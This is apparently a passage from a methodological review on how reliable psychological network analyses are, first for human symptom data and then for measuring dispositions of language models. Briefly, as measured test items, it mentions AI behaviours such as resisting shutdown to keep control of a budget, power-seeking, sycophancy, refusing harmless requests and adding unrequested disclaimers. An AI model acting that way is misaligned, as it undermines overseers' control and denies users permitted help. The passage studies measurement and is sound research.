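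In *Statistical evidence in psychological networks*, Huth, Haslbeck and colleagues (2025) applied Bayes factors to 293 networks from 126 published papers. They classed the evidence for or against an edge as strong if it was more than 10 to 1, weak if it was between 3 and 10 to 1, and inconclusive if it was less than 3 to 1. The evidence was inconclusive for one-third of the edges, weak for about half, and strong for fewer than 20%. Larger samples gave more robust results.

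In a typical network of 16 nodes, these proportions would leave about 40 of the 120 possible edges undecided. Edges in the weak category are also uncertain. If the prior odds are even, evidence of 3 to 1 leaves a 25% chance that a conclusion about an edge is wrong. *Statistical Evidence in Psychological Networks* concludes that readers should be cautious about individual edges, but not that the published results are flawed.

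This is probably the best available evidence on the dispute, because it covers many research teams and doesn't depend on two surveys with an unusual interview. It comes from a group at the University of Amsterdam, where much of network psychometrics began, so it's hard to dismiss as an attack from outside the field. The exact shares depend on how large the researcher assumes, before seeing the data, an edge is likely to be if it exists. Expecting large edges makes a small one look more like no edge. A Bayes factor also can't establish whether an edge is causal. With enough data, the false edge that measurement noise created between warmth and risk-taking would get strong support.

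### Which details recur?

Research on PTSD gives some idea of which details of a network replicate. Misitano and colleagues describe two earlier reviews, one of 20 studies and the other a meta-analysis of 33. Both found that centrality varied a lot between networks, and the meta-analysis found no symptom that was the most central in every network. Some symptoms, including recurrent thoughts of the trauma, were often among the most central, and amnesia was consistently among the least central.

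Two of the strongest edges were the same in both reviews. One joined being easily startled to being constantly on guard, and the other joined avoiding thoughts of the trauma to avoiding activities that are reminders of it. (The reviews probably share many studies, so they aren't independent confirmation.)

Misitano and colleagues reviewed 12 studies of children and adolescents, averaging 697 participants each. The central symptoms again varied from study to study, although strong physical reactions to reminders of the trauma were often among them. The strongest edges joined symptoms that psychiatrists already group together.

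Strong edges and extreme outliers therefore seem to replicate fairly well, but they are also the results we least need a network to find. Few clinicians would be surprised that the two kinds of avoidance go together, and the edge between them may partly reflect two ways of asking nearly the same question. A network would be most useful for finding moderate links that nobody expected, and those are the least likely to replicate.

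### What the two sides now accept

Neal and co-workers criticised psychologists for drawing conclusions from networks before anyone had replicated them, and for misusing centrality. In *Reply to 'Critiques of network analysis of multivariate data in psychological science'*, Borsboom, Deserno and colleagues (2022) denied having ignored these problems but largely accepted the critics' recommendations, agreeing that researchers should base their inferences on robust findings and interpret centrality with caution. They also said sampling variability normally makes it unrealistic to expect a network to replicate completely.

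They only partly agreed that researchers should avoid strong causal claims about individuals when the data come solely from differences between people. They argued that such data can still be relevant to individuals, as when comparisons between people helped show that smoking causes lung cancer. The example supports their point, but smoking is a single well-measured cause with a large effect, which is much easier to establish than a hundred small links among symptoms.

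The original dispute remains unresolved. Borsboom and colleagues still say that the 2017 study by Forbes and colleagues contains programming errors and used inadequate measures of replication. They deliberately left that study and the commentary by Steinley and colleagues out of their introduction to network analysis. Forbes and colleagues have not withdrawn their view that unstable conclusions about individual symptoms undermine the whole approach. Neither side has proposed a replication rate below which a network would be too unreliable to use.

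## How far can a network estimated on language models be trusted?

The dispute over human networks concerned samples of hundreds or thousands of people. Researchers who study language models usually have far fewer cases. They also face problems that psychologists mostly don't, such as having one language model grade all the others.

### Too few cases

A network of $p$ dispositions has $p(p-1)/2$ possible edges. That makes 276 for the 24 dispositions of Hunter and colleagues, 666 for the 37 behaviours of Petrova and Burden, and 2,211 for the 67 behaviours of Ong and colleagues. The data available for estimating these edges vary a great deal. (Hunter and colleagues used only 19 of their dispositions when they analysed altered copies.)

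| What a case is | Cases | Dispositions | Possible edges | 95% margin around a weak edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A language model | 24 | 37 | 666 | None without a penalty |
| An altered copy of one language model | 73–89 | 19 | 171 | About ±0.25 |
| An ordinary answer from one language model | 1,288–2,039 | 67 | 2,211 | About ±0.05 |

With 24 language models and 37 behaviours, the table has fewer rows than columns. At least 14 independent linear combinations of the behaviours therefore don't vary across the models, and ordinary partial correlations can't be computed. The graphical lasso still returns a network because its penalty makes up for the missing information, but the result depends heavily on that penalty. By the same rough calculation as before, an edge needs a partial correlation of about 0.35 to improve the EBIC when $\gamma$ is 0, and about 0.59 when $\gamma$ is 0.5.

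If a general alignment factor alone produced the average correlation of 0.54 between these behaviours, each of the 666 edges would have a true weight of about 0.03. A researcher would need more than 5,000 language models to distinguish a single edge from zero.

Altered copies are easier to produce, but 80 of them still don't go far. For a partial correlation $r$ with $k$ other dispositions held constant, Fisher's transformation gives the interval

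$$\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r} \;\pm\; \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{N-k-3}},$$

which the researcher then converts back into correlations. With 80 copies and 19 dispositions, $k$ is 17, so the margin is 1.96 divided by the square root of 60, or 0.253. An estimated edge of 0.20 becomes 0.203 on the transformed scale, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.46. Converted back, that is −0.05 to 0.43. The data are therefore compatible with no edge and with a very strong one.

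If the true edge were 0.20, a study of this size would detect it only about one time in three. Reducing the margin of error to 0.05 would take roughly 1,400 copies. The effective sample is also smaller than 80, because Hunter and colleagues targeted the same disposition in up to four ways, and four copies that all became more narcissistic provide less information than four unrelated ones.

Ordinary answers from one language model are the most plentiful kind of case. But testing each of the 2,211 possible edges at the 5% level would still produce about 110 false edges if no real edges existed.

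### Language models have relatives

Counting language models as separate cases also exaggerates how much data there is. *LLM DNA* (2025) measures how differently language models behave and builds a family tree from those differences, as biologists do for species. Without using release dates, the method generally recovered the actual history, including the step from Llama 2 to Llama 3. Researchers can't treat models as independent draws from a population if they are similar enough to reveal their ancestry.

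Petrova and Burden's 24 language models came from nine developers, six of which supplied three or four each. If language models from the same developer correlate at 0.7 on each of two behaviours, the 24 provide about as much information on the correlation between those behaviours as 11 unrelated language models would. A correlation would then need to reach about 0.6, instead of 0.4, to be statistically significant.

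Sorting language models by developer doesn't fully solve this. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) compares models' parameters to determine whether one descends from another or both share an ancestor. Its tests showed that a leaked Mistral model was not independent of Meta's Llama 2.

A simple precaution is to repeat the estimation with each developer's language models left out in turn. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* includes this check for its five factors. Most of the structure held up whichever developer was left out. But without OpenAI's four language models, the loadings on the verbosity factor matched the originals poorly, with a congruence of 0.61. A network whose edges depended on one developer in this way would be weak evidence about language models in general.

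### Answers that follow the scale

A larger sample helps only if the scores measure what they are meant to measure. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, argue that language models' scores on psychological tests mostly don't. They gave 56 language models, all trained to act as assistants, a 300-item personality questionnaire and a set of risk-taking tests, and compared the results with those of large human samples.

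Their method relies on questions that point in opposite directions. Someone who is anxious should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool". A respondent who agrees with both is following the scale and ignoring the content. Meyer and colleagues write the answer of respondent $i$ to question $j$ as

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_i$ is the respondent's trait, $b_i$ is their bias towards one end of the scale, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. The direction $k_j$ is +1 for a question like the first and −1 for a reversed question like the second. Respondents' averages on the two kinds of question should correlate negatively if respondents differ mainly in the trait, and positively if they differ mainly in bias.

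For neuroticism it was −0.82 in people and +0.68 in language models. Across the Big Five traits, bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between language models, compared with 9% to 16% of the variation between people. Five of the language models gave the same answer to every question on the personality test, but leaving them out did not change the pattern.

Behavioural tests had the same problem. A language model may prefer the option labelled B whether or not B is the risky one. Answers to different questions correlated at 0.61 on average in tests with few or no reversed questions, which would normally suggest a coherent trait, but the average was close to zero in balanced tests.

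This kind of bias can create a whole network. After the usual rescoring of reversed questions, a respondent's average score on a disposition, apart from noise, is

$$\text{score}_i = \theta_i + (1-2q)\,b_i,$$

where $q$ is the share of reversed questions. Suppose two unrelated dispositions each have only forward questions, the same bias affects both, and it accounts for 85% of the variance. Their scores then correlate at 0.85. If one test uses only reversed questions instead, the correlation is −0.85, and if either test is balanced, it is zero. A researcher could therefore create, remove or reverse an edge by choosing different questions.

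Centrality would be no more reliable, because the bias acts like a latent factor with a loading proportional to $1-2q$. When the dispositions are otherwise unrelated and equally variable, the most central ones are therefore those with the fewest reversed questions. Meyer and colleagues found that a language model's bias was more consistent within one type of test than between types, so the true effect is probably smaller than in this example.

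More capable language models had less bias, but still some. On a scale where people averaged 0.09, proprietary language models averaged 0.23 and open ones 0.48. These tests date from the spring of 2026, so newer language models may do better. The study treated each language model as one respondent in its default state, so the result may not hold for differences between personas within one language model.

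*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) is more favourable. Repeating the same tests gave stable profiles that differed between language models, although the profiles also varied with the test's language and answer format. The two studies are compatible because Meyer and colleagues found that the bias itself is stable, so a stable profile can reflect a stable bias in how a model uses the scale.

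### Self-reports and behaviour

Questionnaires designed for people may suit language models badly, since many of the items are about things like going to parties. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* instead uses 300 questions about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. The researcher registered the plan in advance and put each question to 25 language models 30 times. The answers produced five reliable factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

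The same language models then replied to 20 ordinary user requests, five times each. Three language models rated all 2,500 replies, and 151 people rated 300 of them. Human and language-model ratings of how the models behaved agreed moderately, with an average correlation of 0.51. Self-reports correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09.

Guardedness is the most informative case because people's ratings of it were the most reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average (by about two standard deviations), but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as a little less guarded than average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average. Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40 between self-reports and human ratings, but a sample of 25 is too small to establish that correlation.

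Part of the gap may come from the change of format, since multiple-choice scenarios and direct questions about the same tendency also ranked the language models differently, with an average correlation of −0.07. Either way, a network of self-reports could replicate perfectly and still be useless for forecasting spillover in behaviour, because it would describe how language models answer questions about themselves.

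### Edges that come from the grading

Hunter and colleagues, Ong and colleagues, and Petrova and Burden all avoided this problem by grading what language models wrote in response to realistic prompts. But they used other language models as judges, and a judge's habits can make unrelated dispositions appear linked.

Answer length, for example, can make a judge's grades on unrelated dispositions correlate. In the 25-model study, the judges' ratings of verbosity correlated 0.87 with the number of words, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. If length correlates 0.5 with a judge's grades on each of two otherwise unrelated dispositions, the two sets of grades will correlate 0.25 with each other. Researchers can hold length constant, but if some language models express a disposition by writing more, this also removes part of what they wanted to measure.

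Other shared habits are harder to identify. Self-reported responsiveness correlated 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. The correlation with the judges' ratings remained after adjusting for length, formatting and enthusiasm. Language models may have a common idea of a good assistant that people don't fully share, although the difference between the two correlations was only just significant.

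Checking the judge against people doesn't rule out such habits. Petrova and Burden's judge gave scores close to those of human raters, but it and the raters rarely picked out the same faults in the answers (an F1 score of 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement). If a judge lowers scores for some unlisted reason, such as an unpleasant tone, it may do so for many behaviours at once. Checking it against a second language model is even weaker because that model may have the same habit.

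Overlapping questions can also create edges. Hunter and colleagues took more care over this than most, but their filter removed a question only if it overlapped too much with more than one other disposition. For example, a self-preservation question about an AI system that resists shutdown to keep control of a budget might overlap only with power-seeking. That question could pass the filter, and it would be enough to create a false edge between the two dispositions.

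### Direct comparisons with human networks

Two research groups have estimated the same kind of network for people and for language models. If the human and model networks differ, a developer can't use published human networks to decide which dispositions of a language model are central, though both kinds could still be useful.

Ranjan and Odegaard compared centrality as well as clusters in their networks of imagined scenes and sensations. The human data came from Florida, Poland and London, and each language-model network came from 600 simulated people. The median correlation of expected influence, a measure of centrality, was 0.66 between human networks on one questionnaire and 0.76 on the other. Between human and language-model networks, it was 0.13 and 0.09.

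The correlations between human samples are inflated because many of the comparisons involve overlapping groups. For example, the full Polish sample had a correlation of 0.999 with a combined sample from Poland and Florida, but it made up three-quarters of that combined sample. Correlations between separate samples were lower, at 0.60 for Florida and Poland and 0.43 for Florida and London. These are still much higher than the typical correlations between people and language models.

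The instructions about imagery may explain this difference, as they may explain the missing clusters. They moved the average total from 43 to 141 on a scale from 32 to 160. A common influence that strong would leave 32 scenes with similar, very weak edges, so noise would largely decide which scene ranked first. Ranjan and Odegaard also tested only Gemma and Llama models. Letting the models see their earlier answers raised agreement with people in a few cases, to 0.55 at best.

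*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) studies digital twins, which are language models that receive information about a particular real person and answer as that person would. Its first personality test used a dataset of 2,058 Americans, four language models, and seven amounts and kinds of personal information.

They compared the networks at two levels. Configural invariance means that the questions form the same clusters in both networks. Metric invariance means that each question is also equally well connected within its cluster in both networks, so it tests something close to centrality. They tested metric invariance by shuffling people and twins between the two groups, much as the network comparison test does.

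The clusters were often similar. With Gemma-4-31B, the twins reproduced the five expected personality clusters whatever information they received, while with the other language models they often did so only after the researchers removed some questions. But none of the comparisons achieved metric invariance. More than half of the questions differed significantly in how strongly they connected to their clusters, and the connections were often stronger in the twins.

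A second test, which used another questionnaire and 702 people, was more encouraging because fewer than half of the questions showed significant differences. That may be partly because a smaller sample detects fewer differences. The human network also did not form five clean clusters in that test, so it was a less clear standard for comparison.

More personal information made the twins' answers more accurate but didn't make their networks equivalent to human ones. Good predictions of individual answers therefore don't guarantee a correct network.

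### Exaggerated correlations

Language models also tend to exaggerate how strongly human traits go together. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From Five Dimensions to Many*, gave language models the answers of 816 Chinese participants to 20 personality questions and asked the models to predict the same people's answers on nine other scales. With Gemini 2.5, the correlations between predicted scores followed the human ones closely ($R^2 = 0.92$) but were about 1.42 times as large. Every model they tested exaggerated these correlations to some extent.

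Hsu and colleagues showed that their larger language models still exaggerated the human correlations after those correlations were corrected for measurement error. Not all of the smallest of their 14 models exaggerated them.

Some exaggeration is normal in prediction. A person's stress depends partly on circumstances that a personality test doesn't cover. A prediction leaves those out, so predicted scores on different scales resemble each other more than real ones do. Correcting for measurement error doesn't remove this effect. Liu and colleagues also found that the language models with the most accurate predictions exaggerated the most, which fits this explanation.

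If every correlation grows by the same factor, one might expect the network to keep its shape. It doesn't. Applying the factor of 1.42 to the earlier chain of warmth, sycophancy and risk-taking gives:

| Pair | True correlation | True edge | Exaggerated correlation | Resulting edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth and sycophancy | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Sycophancy and risk-taking | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
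| Warmth and risk-taking | 0.30 | 0 | 0.43 | −0.49 |

The estimated network has a strong negative edge between warmth and risk-taking, although the true network has none. If sycophancy were the only connection between the two traits, their correlations with it, 0.85 and 0.71, would imply a correlation of 0.60 between them. The exaggerated correlation is only 0.43, and the negative edge accounts for the gap. Measurement noise has the opposite effect, and in the earlier example it produced a spurious positive edge of 0.08. Both effects could occur in a network of personas, and a researcher could not easily separate them by looking at the final edges.

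### What repeated runs, random assignment and fresh samples can fix

Language models have some large advantages over patients as subjects. They can answer the same question many times without remembering it, and researchers can assign them to any intervention and generate new data whenever they need it.

Averaging repeated runs reduces random noise. If 40% of the variance in a single run is noise, averaging 15 runs reduces the share to about 4%, and the false edge of 0.08 shrinks to about 0.02. But averaging doesn't reduce a stable response bias or a judge's preference for long answers. Repeated runs also don't add cases. In the 25-model study, the researcher gave each of 15 runs a weight of one-fifteenth in the factor analysis, so the sample size remained 25.

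If researchers start from identical copies of a model and randomly choose which intervention each copy receives, differences between developers can't explain why two dispositions move together. They also need several training runs per intervention to separate its effect from chance, but Hunter and colleagues could run only one.

Random assignment can't make an intervention precise. Zhang and Ma give the example of telling a language model to answer as a 65-year-old, which may also bring in assumptions about retirement, health and income. Every copy given the instruction also gets any such assumptions, so choosing the copies at random doesn't separate their effects from the effect of age. The same problem arises with training data that shows warmth and carelessness together.

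Researchers can also randomise the order of the options and the direction of the questions. Response bias cancels out of a score when half of the questions are worded in each direction. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the answer scale on a random half of the questions, which would take less work than rewriting them. Nobody has tested this, though reversing the scale on every question did not help. The scores may contain little besides this bias, however, since the language models' answers on balanced tests hardly correlated.

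The best way to narrow wide intervals is to collect new samples. With 2,000 independent cases and 19 dispositions, the interval for an edge of 0.20 runs from 0.16 to 0.24, instead of from −0.05 to 0.43. For a network within one language model, a researcher can generate that many personas or answers fairly easily. Fine-tuned copies are harder to produce and would need varied training data, because a thousand copies trained on nearly the same examples would mostly duplicate each other.

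More data also makes false edges look more certain, including those caused by a judge's bias toward long answers. The same judge graded both halves of Ong and colleagues' steering matrix, so the agreement between the halves can't rule out errors by the judge. Spillover also agreed well across Hunter and colleagues' three language models, but they shared a judge and much of their training data. Human ratings of a random subset of answers would be a better check, provided that people rate enough answers on each disposition to estimate the correlations between dispositions.

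Fresh samples can't add independent families of language models either. A researcher could train many small models from scratch on different data, but the networks estimated on them might not resemble those of the much larger language models that people use.
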